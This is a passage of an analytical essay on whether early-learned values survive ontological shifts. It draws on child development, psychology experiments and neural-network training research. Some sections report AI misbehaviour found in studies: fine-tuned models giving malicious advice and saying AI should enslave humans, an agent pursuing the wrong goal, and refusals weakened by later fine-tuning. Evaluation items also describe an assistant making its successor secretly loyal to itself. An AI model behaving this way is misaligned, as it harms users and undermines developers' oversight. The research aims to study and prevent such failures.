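Pope's claim requires values to form before scientific concepts do, and this seems right for concern about people. In "Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees" (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that nearly all the 18-month-olds they tested helped an adult at least once, for instance by handing back a marker he had dropped. Helping someone isn't quite the same as caring about them, but these infants were years away from learning any biology.

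Young children think that whatever moves is alive. They count the sun and the wind as living things, and many deny that flowers and trees are. By about the age of eight, they usually connect life with eating, breathing and growing instead, according to research reviewed in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016). Children who know that a dog has to eat and breathe to stay alive may not yet know that it is made of cells, so most children care about people long before they can describe them in terms of cells.

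Concern for animals may change over those years. In "Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do" (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when they could not save everyone. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Almost all the adults chose one human over even a hundred dogs.

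This complicates Turner's observation. A woman may still love dogs at 30 but rank a dog far lower relative to a human stranger than she did at six. Someone who saw only that she still fed her dog would miss the change. But the results give no evidence that learning biology causes this change. As they grow up, children also learn where meat comes from and how the adults around them treat animals. Wilks and colleagues also compared people of different ages rather than following the same children over time.

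### Early ideas that stay

Learning the science doesn't seem to erase a child's earlier beliefs. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half the statements had the same answer in a child's theory and in science, such as "fish are alive". The other half had different answers; for example, a young child would say that the sun is alive and coral is not, and a biologist would say the reverse. If the scientific theory had replaced the child's, the students should have found both kinds equally easy.

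When judging statements about physiology, including those about life, students got 94 per cent of the non-conflicting statements right but only 71 per cent of the conflicting ones, which also took them about half a second longer. They were less accurate on conflicting statements in all ten subjects tested, from fractions to evolution. They were also slower in all ten, though in two the delay was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

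Shtulman and Valcarcel's fuller study, published in 2012, tested 150 students, as Scientific American reported, and found the conflict for 86 per cent of the 50 concepts. Shtulman and Harrington then repeated the test with 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The conflicting statements delayed the students by 0.36 seconds and the older adults by 0.69 seconds. Older people answered everything more slowly, which may explain part of that difference. Still, the delay remained after four more decades of knowing the scientific theory. Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others, but the conflicting statements still slowed them by nearly half a second.

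Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Biology professors at Yale took longer to classify plants as alive than to classify animals as alive. When researchers asked what it means to be alive, people with Alzheimer's disease tended to mention movement, as young children do, while healthy people of the same age tended to mention eating or breathing. Teaching doesn't quickly remove the conflict between intuition and science. In *Can Science Beat Out Intuition?*, 138 undergraduates were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, both before and after a tutorial on the science of life or of matter.

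The same thing happens with ideas about persons. Christians believe that God is never mistaken, but people ordinarily assume that anyone with a mind can be. Barlev found in three experiments that believers were slower and less accurate on statements where such a doctrine conflicts with their ordinary assumptions about persons. Believers evidently still used the everyday concept of a person, even though they had sincerely accepted an exception to it.

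These results support the first part of Pope's claim, that a learner has several ontologies at once. A critic could still say that the students had a loose collection of separate beliefs, some scientific and some not. This is a version of the sceptic's reply about the child and her dog. Shtulman and Harrington preferred to call these beliefs theories, because the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in each of the ten subjects. They also thought it would be odd to call a scientist's beliefs about nature fragmented.

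The experiments show one early theory surviving beside a later one, but Pope makes a slightly different claim, that a child has many ontologies before she learns any science and that her values form across all of them. The results fit the rival view equally well, since a value tied only to the everyday concept of a dog could last for life if the concept did too. The experiments also didn't test values, because participants could judge whether coral is alive without caring about it.

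Learning that a dog is made of cells contradicts almost nothing a child believes about dogs, whereas biology contradicts the child's theory that the sun is alive. The everyday concept of a dog should therefore persist even more easily than that theory does.

### Empathy under a biological explanation

If early concepts last, the important question is how people respond when shown the newer description. Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) showed such descriptions to American psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*.

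In Lebowitz and Ahn's first study, 132 clinicians read about patients with schizophrenia and with social phobia. For each disorder, they read one case explained by genes and the brain and another explained by the patient's life history. The researchers varied which case went with which explanation, so that differences between the patients' symptoms would cancel out. The clinicians rated how well words such as "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings towards each patient. They reported less empathy when the explanation was biological. A second study, with 105 clinicians and cases of depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder, found the same effect. Medical doctors reported less empathy than the other clinicians overall, but the biological explanation lowered empathy in both groups.

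Lebowitz and Ahn also asked about distress, using words like "troubled" and "disturbed", to check whether the life histories were simply more upsetting to read. The life histories did not cause more distress than the biological explanations. In a third study, 106 clinicians read explanations that all contained both kinds of information in different proportions, and they still felt less empathy when the biology predominated.

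This result seems to count somewhat against the most important part of Pope's claim, that values extend to scientific concepts. The clinicians had cared about people since childhood and had known for years that people have genes and neurons. If their concern had extended fully to people described in those terms, one might expect it to be equally strong under either explanation. The clinicians look more like the half-linked learner in the worked example, which still valued visiting its friend under the new description, but less than before.

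But the two explanations described different facts, not the same facts at two levels. A patient whose depression began after a bad childhood has a different history from one whose depression runs in the family, and the childhood explanation includes events to sympathise with that the genetic one leaves out. For a fair comparison, the clinicians would have to read about the same events in everyday terms and in terms of cells. Lebowitz and Ahn also had no condition without an explanation, so they could not tell whether the biological explanation lowered empathy or the life-history explanation raised it.

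They doubted that the effect would extend to physical illness, where biological explanations are normal and the symptoms seem less central to who someone is. A biological explanation might even increase sympathy for someone with a physical illness by removing blame. Anaemia is a physical illness, so the clinicians' reaction to schizophrenia is weak evidence about how the girl would react to her dog's anaemia.

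Other research suggests that biological explanations change several attitudes, in different directions. *Comparison of the Effects of a Genetic, a Mild Encephalitis, and a Psychosocial Causal Explanation of Schizophrenia on Stigmatizing Attitudes* cites a meta-analysis of 28 experiments in which such explanations reduced blame but made people with mental disorders seem more dangerous and less likely to recover. *Languaging psychopathology* expresses more doubt about the reduction in blame. If the same explanation makes someone both more forgiving and more frightened, there may be no single answer to whether her values carried over.

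### Punishment after neuroscience

The best-known experiments on whether a mechanical view of people changes how we want them treated are about blame. In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) distinguished retributive reasons for punishing a criminal (he deserves to suffer) from consequentialist ones (punishing him will do some good, such as deterring others). They predicted that people who came to see human behaviour as mechanical would lose interest in retribution but still care about the good consequences.

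In a survey of 244 Americans, people who believed more strongly in free will supported retributive punishment more. Their belief made almost no difference to their support for consequentialist punishment.

In a later experiment with 46 students, half read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that rejects free will and presents people as mechanisms, and the rest read a passage on another topic. All then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. They were told that treatment would almost certainly stop him from reoffending and that further prison would deter nobody, which left retribution as the main reason to keep him locked up. The students who had read Crick's argument recommended about five years in prison, and the others about ten.

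Crick's passage argues openly against free will, so the students might have been responding to that argument rather than to the science. The next experiment, with 88 students, used neuroscience articles that did not mention free will, morality or responsibility. They described brain-imaging studies in which people's actions did not match their sense of having intended them. Students who read these articles blamed the killer less than students who read about nuclear power and headache remedies, and recommended shorter sentences, averaging 3.1 rather than 3.8 on a seven-point scale.

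The last study comes closest to Turner's biology lesson. Shariff and colleagues asked students in an introductory neuroscience course and a geography course, 68 in total, to sentence a criminal on the first day of class and again on the last, ten weeks later. The neuroscience students' average sentence fell from 3.41 to 2.91, a statistically significant drop. The geography students' average fell from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not statistically significant.

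Punitiveness fell by half a point among neuroscience students and by a quarter of a point among geography students, but the difference between these drops was far from significant (p = 0.64). If neuroscience had no more effect than geography, samples of this size would still produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three. Students who felt they had learned more about the brain did become more lenient, but their grades did not predict the change. The students had also chosen their own courses.

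The two laboratory experiments are small, and related findings have not held up well. Shariff and colleagues took the Crick passage from a 2008 study by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, who had reported that reading it made people more likely to cheat. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat that result, all of which failed. These attempts tested cheating, not punishment, so they don't directly refute the later experiments. Genschow and colleagues (2022) pooled 145 experiments of this general kind, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*. According to the summary in Nautilus' *Do we have free will*, the manipulations have only a small and temporary effect, and belief in free will doesn't seem to affect people's behaviour in any way that matters.

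Even if the effect on punishment is real, it isn't clearly a failure for Pope. If someone thinks a killer deserves to suffer because he could have chosen otherwise, and then stops believing that he could have, she has a reason to change her mind about what he deserves. By the standard of the previous section, this may be a justified revision, like Parfit's. The clinicians are harder to excuse in this way, because warmth towards a patient shouldn't depend on whether a gene or a bereavement made him ill.

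The experiments also concern the causes of decisions rather than what people are made of. Participants read that brain activity produces decisions, which challenges a belief about choice. Learning only that the killer's body is made of cells does not challenge that belief, and there is no obvious reason it should lead people to give him a shorter sentence.

### A belief that fear ignores

Values can also stay the same when a new belief gives people a reason to change them. In "Death and the Self" (2018), Shaun Nichols and colleagues compared Tibetan Buddhist monks with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. The monks, whose tradition teaches that there is no lasting self, denied more strongly than the other groups that a self continues through life. Nichols and colleagues expected the monks to fear death less and be more generous, since on that view nobody lasts long enough to have much to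 lose.

The monks reported a greater fear of death than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a small extension of their own lives so that someone else could live longer. Parfit said he felt less concern for his own future after accepting a similar view, but he was describing only his own experience.

A value that persists like this has not necessarily generalised. The monks' fear may respond to an everyday idea of themselves that years of study leave in place, much as the science professors kept their early ideas about life. If so, they still care about their own survival because the new description never affects the part of the mind responsible for that concern. That fits the rival explanation better than Pope's. The groups also differ in many ways besides this belief (monks may think about death more often, for example), and the doctrine is about the self, not what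 bodies are made of.

### Human ontological crises

Some people say that a scientific picture of the world did shake their values. According to Arbital, when such a person pictures a cloud of atoms, the desires that respond to her everyday picture of a person don't respond. She concludes that no arrangement of atoms could matter, and since she has learned that everything is an arrangement of atoms, she also concludes that nothing matters. On this account, she could go through such a crisis without losing any of her values, because she tested them on a representation they were never attached to and trusted the result.

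Pope would have to say that this is unusual, because he expects values to extend to new representations. He might add that few people practise making decisions about atoms. Arbital's account also assumes that evolution connected desires to particular representations, which Turner's argument about the genome disputes. But the account could work without that assumption, since learned desires could also be tied to particular representations and not be triggered by new ones.

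Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) treats the problem as more general. Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, imagined a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house and has a world model made up of coins, furniture and pets. A prankster "upgrades" the model to particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can only take household objects as input, not particles.

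Dai thought that people's everyday models resemble the robot's original one. They divide the world into oneself, other people and what he called dumb matter. A person's pain is almost a label attached to her in such a model, and being selfish only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. When people learn physics, they keep the old model and the old values, and add rules for consulting physics on the few occasions when it helps. Dai admired this as a clever solution because nobody has to work out which movements of particles constitute pain.

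Dai saw that this rival explanation would stop working if a society came to include people who had a great many copies running on different kinds of hardware, or who had merged into groups with no clear boundaries. The division into self and others would no longer fit, and people would have to decide what they care about in other terms. Pope's account gives a reason to hope that their values would extend to this case, but Dai thought there might be no satisfactory way to translate them. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation, and evolution may have left them with a model too haphazard to allow one. Dai suggested that nihilism might then be a legitimate response.

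A commenter on the post replied that values stated in everyday terms are already about the real world. The world determines a person's everyday picture of it, and that picture determines her judgement, so the two steps together assign a value to the world. This is the same idea as de Blanc's U∘φ, and it works as long as the first step does, but it can't be used to value a group mind that the everyday picture can't represent.

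People disagree even about which human experiences count as ontological crises. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear example, because a believer's goals may stop making sense and have to be rebuilt. Dai thought this was a mild case at most, because removing God from the believer's world still leaves self, other people and matter, which is a much smaller change than moving from either view to a world of particles. One commenter objected that the change would be enormous for someone who cared about avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Dai doubted that anyone really has that priority, since religious people often break what they believe are God's commands.

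The most detailed case in the discussion comes from a commenter who stopped believing that the universe has a meaning. For about two weeks he was depressed and saw no point in existing. He then decided that he cared about things because his genes and atoms happened to be arranged in a way that made him care, and he found that he enjoyed life more than before. Like Dai's other examples, this is an anecdote, and people who noticed nothing when they learned about atoms have less reason to write about it. Moreover, the commenter lost a belief about meaning, not his concept of a person. He mentioned atoms only to explain why he cares. He did not report having to translate anything he cared about into atoms, and by his account he began to care again in the same terms as before.

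## Do neural networks learn broad concepts first, and do their early values last?

Researchers can choose what an artificial neural network learns first, save copies of it during training, and look inside each copy afterwards. Nobody has this control over a child, because we can't decide when she starts to care about people or keep her from learning biology until she does. With networks, researchers can check whether concepts like "person" and "animal" form before scientific ones, and whether values trained early survive later training.

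### Why a network might learn broad distinctions first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the order in which a very simple network learns. The network has three layers of units joined by two sets of adjustable weights. It takes the name of a living thing and predicts its properties, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each example to reduce the error. Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, which makes the mathematics solvable.

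Suppose the network learns the facts below, which slightly enlarge an example that Saxe and colleagues used.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent patterns and gives each a strength, s, which reflects how much of the table it explains. The strongest pattern here is what all four living things have in common. The second strongest separates animals from plants. The two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

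If every pattern starts at the same tiny strength, ε, the time the network needs to learn one is

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the size of the weight changes. Doubling a pattern's strength roughly halves the time. This happens because the two sets of weights multiply each other, so each set learns faster as the other grows, and a strong pattern soon pulls ahead. A network with only one set of weights has no such feedback. It needs a time of τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s at all.

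With ε set to 0.001, the formulas give these times. The last column shows how strongly the network would predict that a salmon can fly if the network had learned only that row and the rows above it.

| Pattern | Strength (s) | Time with two sets of weights | Time with one set | "A salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ | 0.25 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ | 0.5 |
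| Canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ | 0 |

At first the network gives every living thing a score of 0.25 for flying, because one in four flies. Once it distinguishes animals from plants, it gives both animals, the canary and the salmon, 0.5. It corrects the salmon's score only when it distinguishes the two animals from each other. These stages overlap in practice, so the salmon's score peaks at about 0.38 in this example. Saxe and colleagues compared such temporary errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

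The order in which a network learns distinctions depends on the data, and broad ones don't always come first. If the species within a group differ sharply enough from each other, the narrow distinctions are stronger and the network learns them first. Some categories are too weak to learn at all. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can learn a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 features, but not a category of 30 items that tend to share 30 features.

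The theory suggests that a language model should learn "person" before "cell", because its training text mentions people far more often than cells. But the mathematics doesn't require a network to learn about wholes before parts. The theory's hierarchy consists of kinds, such as animals, birds and canaries, whereas a cell is part of a canary.

### What happens to a property learned early

Saxe and colleagues also asked what the network would conclude if it learned a new fact about one familiar item. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, a book on how networks could acquire everyday knowledge, had already simulated such conclusions. Saxe and colleagues derived a formula for them. If the network learns that item i has a new property, it extends the property to item j with strength

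(hᵢ · hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ‖²,

where h is the pattern of activity that an item produces in the middle layer. The more alike the two patterns, the further the property spreads. The table shows the results for a new property of the canary, taught at three different stages.

| What the network has learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also animals or plants | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
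| Also the separate species | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

If the network learns a property of the canary early in training, it therefore applies that property to everything, but if it learns the property late, it applies it mostly to the canary. Children similarly generalize more narrowly as they grow up.

Saxe and colleagues didn't discuss values, but suppose the new property is "worth protecting" and the network goes on learning. In their model, a finer distinction adds a new direction to the middle layer's activity and doesn't change the established ones. If nothing changes the value's own weights, the canary keeps its full score of 1 after the network learns to tell the species apart. The early value thus survives an ontological shift that adds finer concepts, without any special mechanism to preserve it, much as Pope predicted.

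The value also keeps its early breadth. A network that came to value canaries before it could tell animals from plants would keep valuing roses just as much, unless later experience corrected it. Learning the value early makes it last here, but doesn't ensure that it applies to the right things. The result also depends on the old directions not changing, and they did change in the example of the frozen value function.

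The same formula is relevant to Pope's claim that many kinds of learner would end up equally robust. It uses only the similarities between items, so two networks with the same similarities would extend a new value to the same things, even if no unit in one matched any unit in the other. Saxe and colleagues proved that networks trained in the same environment must share these similarities if they solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this, but those that start from large ones can give the same answers to every training question and still differ in which items they represent as similar. A value taught to two such networks might then spread differently.

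### Concepts in half-trained networks

Modern language models are far larger than this network and aren't linear. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and researchers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during it.

Several studies have found that language models learn broad categories before finer ones. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 small, an early language model, began to treat words as members of a class before it learned what was specific to each word. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) used an artificial language whose words fell into large classes, each divided into smaller ones. By training step 69,000, the model had learned the middle-sized categories but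 not the smallest, which took until step 134,000. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traced the order to singular values, as Saxe and colleagues had. In a model trained on simple stories, the patterns that distinguish verbs were stronger than those for finer distinctions such as tense, and broader categories formed faster.

Other studies find that models learn narrow features before broad ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in the Pythia language models begin by detecting single tokens, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans", and develop into concepts that cover groups of words. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports the same progression in a model of English and Japanese. Features for single tokens became common by the middle of training, and features for synonyms and related ideas did so later.

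These results can both be true because the studies measure different things. Jian and Manning looked at the model's predictions, whereas the last two studies looked at individual internal features. A model could treat verbs as a group in its predictions long before any one feature stands for "verb". In the theory, strength also depends on frequency, so a very common token may be easier to learn than a broad but rare idea.

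The bilingual model raises a difficulty for Pope's mechanism. In the example about a sick friend, all the everyday descriptions activated one shared code from the start. The bilingual model first developed coherent features for each language, and only later developed features that responded to the same meaning in both. If training had attached a value to a feature halfway through, the value might have been attached only to the English version.

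*Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that image classifiers learn to separate broad groups early in training and specific classes later, as the theory predicts. But the final phase of training removes the relations between broad and specific classes from the network's features. A value attached to those relations could lose its basis even if the network still labelled every photograph correctly. Language models may not lose these relations. *ExpertLens* (2025) found that a language model's internal units grouped concepts such as "dog" and "horse" under "animal", and that this hierarchy settled around checkpoint 4,000.

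All these networks changed their ontologies as they learned, but none of the studies gave a network a value and tracked it through the change. The studies also provide little evidence on whether everyday concepts come before scientific ones. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested 35 categories of words in a small Pythia model. All 35 became detectable between training steps 128 and 1,000, including 19 at step 256. If words for people and words for cells become detectable that close together, a language model has almost no period in which it represents people but not biology.

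### Moral concepts

Moral concepts also form early. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. By training step 1,000, they could usually distinguish a sentence in which someone betrays a woman from one in which someone greets her.

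That test requires little more than recognising the word "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as a lie told to protect a younger brother and a lie told to humiliate him. Probes passed the same accuracy threshold on these at about step 5,000. He warned that the order in which probes pass the threshold mostly reflects how easily each set of sentences can be separated just by counting words.

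In a stricter test, he trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. On the finished model, the probe was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a word-counting program. The probe's accuracy rose from 55 per cent at the start of the model's training to about 82 per cent by step 9,000, within the first 1 per cent of training, and then held steady through the last checkpoint he examined, at step 36,000.

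In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for care, fairness, loyalty and three other kinds of moral concern. The model represented them as distinct but related. Their average similarity was 0.26 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This arrangement appeared early and was similar in models with different designs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separable moral concepts in all seven pretrained models it examined, though the training that turns such models into assistants selectively rearranged them.

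A probe can show that a model distinguishes cruelty from kindness, but not that the distinction influences what the model does. The nurse and the torturer from the earlier example can both tell the two apart. The studies therefore support the idea that models have moral concepts early on that values could be based on, but they don't show whether any values are.

One of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments comes close to testing whether varied experience makes a moral concept sturdier. He took the model at step 1,000 and trained it further on fables and fairy tales, on many statements like "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. Probes then detected moral content about equally well in all three versions. But when he added random noise to the internal activity, the version trained on bare statements tolerated the least. After he corrected for differences in overall activity, it tolerated 1.37 units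 on average, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two.

This seems to favour Pope's emphasis on many descriptions. However, Darwin's prose protected the concept as well as the moral stories did, so it is more likely that memorising a template did damage. The corrected difference between the stories and the statements was also only just statistically significant. The extra training did not change the model's ontology in any way that Reblitz-Richardson measured.

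### Do values trained early last?

Researchers have also varied when a model learns how to behave. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of including human preferences in pretraining, on three tasks. In the recommended method, another model scores each piece of text by how well it fits people's preferences, and the language model learns what high-scoring and low-scoring text looks like. Including preferences in pretraining worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. This was early evidence that learning good behaviour from the start works better than unlearning bad behaviour later. The study didn't involve a new ontology, and it mainly compared two routes to the same goal rather than measuring how long an early preference lasts.

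Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested more directly whether early values last. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on ordinary text. Another was also trained on synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. A third was trained with documents in which the AI systems behaved badly. They then asked each model thousands of questions about what it would do as an AI assistant. Each question had one acceptable option and one harmful one. For example, an assistant designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own.

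The model trained only on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems. The rate also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on questions from sources that the synthetic documents had not covered. Training on text about badly behaved systems raised the rate only from 45 to 51 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so neither 45 nor 51 per cent is strong evidence of a harmful preference.

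All the models then received identical post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It included 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still chose the harmful option only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. So an early influence outlasted a substantial amount of later training.

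But the early start mattered little. Tice and colleagues gave another model its good examples only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, this model chose the harmful option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen good examples throughout. Before post-training, the late examples had changed behaviour more than those spread throughout. If values learned early were especially lasting, we would expect the early start to help more.

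Some early influences did not persist. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved systems chose harmful options less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to find and remove. Each version was trained only once because a run took about 20,000 hours of computing on expensive chips. Small gaps between versions could therefore be due to chance.

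In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied more systematically when they introduced safety data. They trained smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens. All the models began on text without harmful content. The researchers added safety data after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, or never. This data consisted of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals.

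Before any further training, the models that began seeing safety data 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training were the safest when they generated text in the ordinary way. The model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. A network that has never learned what harm is may have no concept of harm to link refusals to.

Sam and colleagues then trained the models on school mathematics problems, because earlier researchers had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In their summary, they report that a start between 20 and 60 per cent gave the strongest protection afterwards, but in the caption to the detailed results they favour 0 or 20 per cent. Only the 20 per cent start does well by both accounts. The earliest start was best when the models generated text using a method that steers away from anything the model has learned to label as harmful. The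 earliest start also made safe and harmful text easiest for a probe to separate.

These results give only modest support for teaching values as early as possible. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so timing wasn't the only difference between the models. More importantly, neither study changed the concepts the models used to understand their choices. Post-training on conversations teaches a model to act as an assistant, and mathematics problems teach it to calculate. Neither replaces its concept of a person or requires it to recognise harm in a description of cells. The studies test whether a value survives more training, which is necessary but not sufficient for surviving an ontological shift.

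### When narrow training changes behaviour widely

Sometimes a small amount of later training changes a model's behavior well beyond what the training examples cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. Afterwards the models gave malicious advice on topics unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

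In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular pattern in how far such changes spread. They compared how often a model showed the trained behaviour in the domain of its training examples with how often it did so in other domains. On a suitable scale, the points for different training settings fell close to a straight line. Training for longer or with larger weight changes mostly moved a model along this line, so reducing either to limit the spread mainly produced a model that had learned less. Models from the Qwen and Llama families followed the same line.

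When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the later layers, unsafe behaviour stayed strong in the trained domain but spread less to others. This fits Pope's imaginary network with three separate layers, in which a reward could give a value only to the layer it changed. How far a value spreads seems to depend on which parts of the network the training changes.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examined how behaviour spreads between contexts. A short prefix at the start of the text can lead a model to adopt a particular persona, or character, and fine-tuning under one prefix may also change behaviour under others. The experimenters first trained the model's default persona, then fine-tuned the model under other prefixes. The earlier training made the effects of the later training spread more widely and brought the internal patterns for those prefixes closer to the pattern for the default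 persona.

In a second experiment, they used ordinary web text to train the model to respond the same way with and without a prefix. This also helped the effects of later fine-tuning spread. In the sick friend example, this would be like strengthening the link between two descriptions before teaching the model what to value. The result is good evidence that links built beforehand can carry a later value from one context to another, but they didn't test whether a value the model already had would survive.

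These studies measured how models behave, not the kinds of things they use to predict the world, so they don't show that personas are Pope's many ontologies. Context does select both, and a model that answers as a doctor and then as a poet may well describe the same patient in different terms. But a model could become malicious and keep exactly the same picture of what people are. Betley's models give no reason to think that their picture changed, since their new advice was still about people, money and computers. Values moved between contexts in all three studies, but there is no sign that an ontology moved with them.

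Learning that spreads widely can weaken early values as easily as it can preserve them. The connections that could carry a child's concern for her friend into a new description could also carry a new indifference back into the old ones. Tice and colleagues tested whether their good examples would protect a model from emergent misalignment, and found that they did not. A model whose good behaviour had survived ordinary post-training was still vulnerable to a small amount of bad training in one narrow field.

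### Goal misgeneralisation and forgetting

An early value can go wrong without weakening. In goal misgeneralisation, a learner remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended, because the two goals always coincided in training. For example, in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often avoided every obstacle, ran past the coin and stopped at the far right.

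The agent failed even though there was no ontological shift, since the game still consisted of coins, walls and enemies. A shift would create more chances for the same failure. For example, a girl might turn out to have valued her dog's living cells rather than the dog.

Forgetting is a different failure, in which later training weakens the value itself. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed the general problem in 1989 with a network that had learned to add one to small numbers. When they taught it to add two, it rapidly forgot how to add one. The same weights stored both skills, and nothing in the second round of training protected the first skill. Saxe and colleagues avoided the problem in their calculation by letting only the weights for the new property change. Fine-tuning usually changes weights that many behaviours share, which is why training a model on harmless mathematics can make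 it less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

Testing a network in familiar situations helps to tell the two failures apart. Langosco's agent would still have collected the coin in levels like those it had trained on, whereas a network that has forgotten a value should do worse even there. After an ontological shift, though, a network may also do worse in familiar situations because the representation that the value's weights take as input has changed, even if the weights themselves are intact, as in the frozen value function example. An experimenter would have to look inside the network to find out whether the weights or the representation had changed.

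## What experiment would test the claim?

To test Pope's claim directly, researchers would give a learner a value, teach it a finer description of the thing it values, and then offer it choices that describe the thing only in the finer terms. No published experiment appears to have done this, though one could be hard to find because researchers have no settled name for the question. Work on ontological crises, such as de Blanc's, is theoretical, and the nearest experiments leave out a step. In *EvoBelief* (2026), for example, AI agents must unlock a door in a small grid world and lift a box in the far room. After 20 attempts, a different key opens the door without warning. The agents have to correct their picture of the world, but their goal is still to lift the box, so the experiment tests their knowledge rather than their values.

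The two experiments below are therefore proposals, and any results given for them are invented.

### A world of creatures made of units

The first experiment takes place in a simulated field, where an experimenter controls everything the learner meets. Creatures called grazers wander and eat grass. Each is made of about 50 units that pass energy to their neighbours, divide and die. A grazer dies when too few of its units can pass energy on. Loose units of the same kinds also lie in heaps around the field.

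The agent is a neural network that predicts what will happen next and decides whether to spend some of its own fuel to keep a grazer out of danger. It can encounter a grazer through 16 everyday descriptions that don't mention units, such as its outline from above, its call, its tracks, its heat, its weight on a bridge, or a line in a shepherd's logbook.

Every agent learns to predict events under all 16 descriptions. The experimenter then rewards one group of agents for protecting grazers under a single description, another group under 4 and a third under all 16, with the same number of rewarded decisions in each group. If the first group had never seen the other 15 descriptions, it would have a poorer world model as well as a narrower value, and the experimenter couldn't tell which of the two mattered.

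Next, the agents see sequences of lists that give each unit's position, energy and neighbours, and learn to predict the next list. They make no decisions and receive no reward. Some sequences end with a view of the field in everyday terms, so an agent can predict accurately only if it works out which clusters of units are grazers, without any labels from the experimenter.

Finally, the agents make choices described only in terms of units. A poison is drifting towards a cluster, and the agent can spend fuel to divert the poison. Half the time the cluster is a grazer, and otherwise it is a heap of the same number of loose units. An agent whose value has extended to units should spend fuel more often to protect the grazer. An agent that has re-bound its value to units as such will spend fuel equally on both, like the girl who turns out to have valued her dog's living cells.

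### Measuring retention

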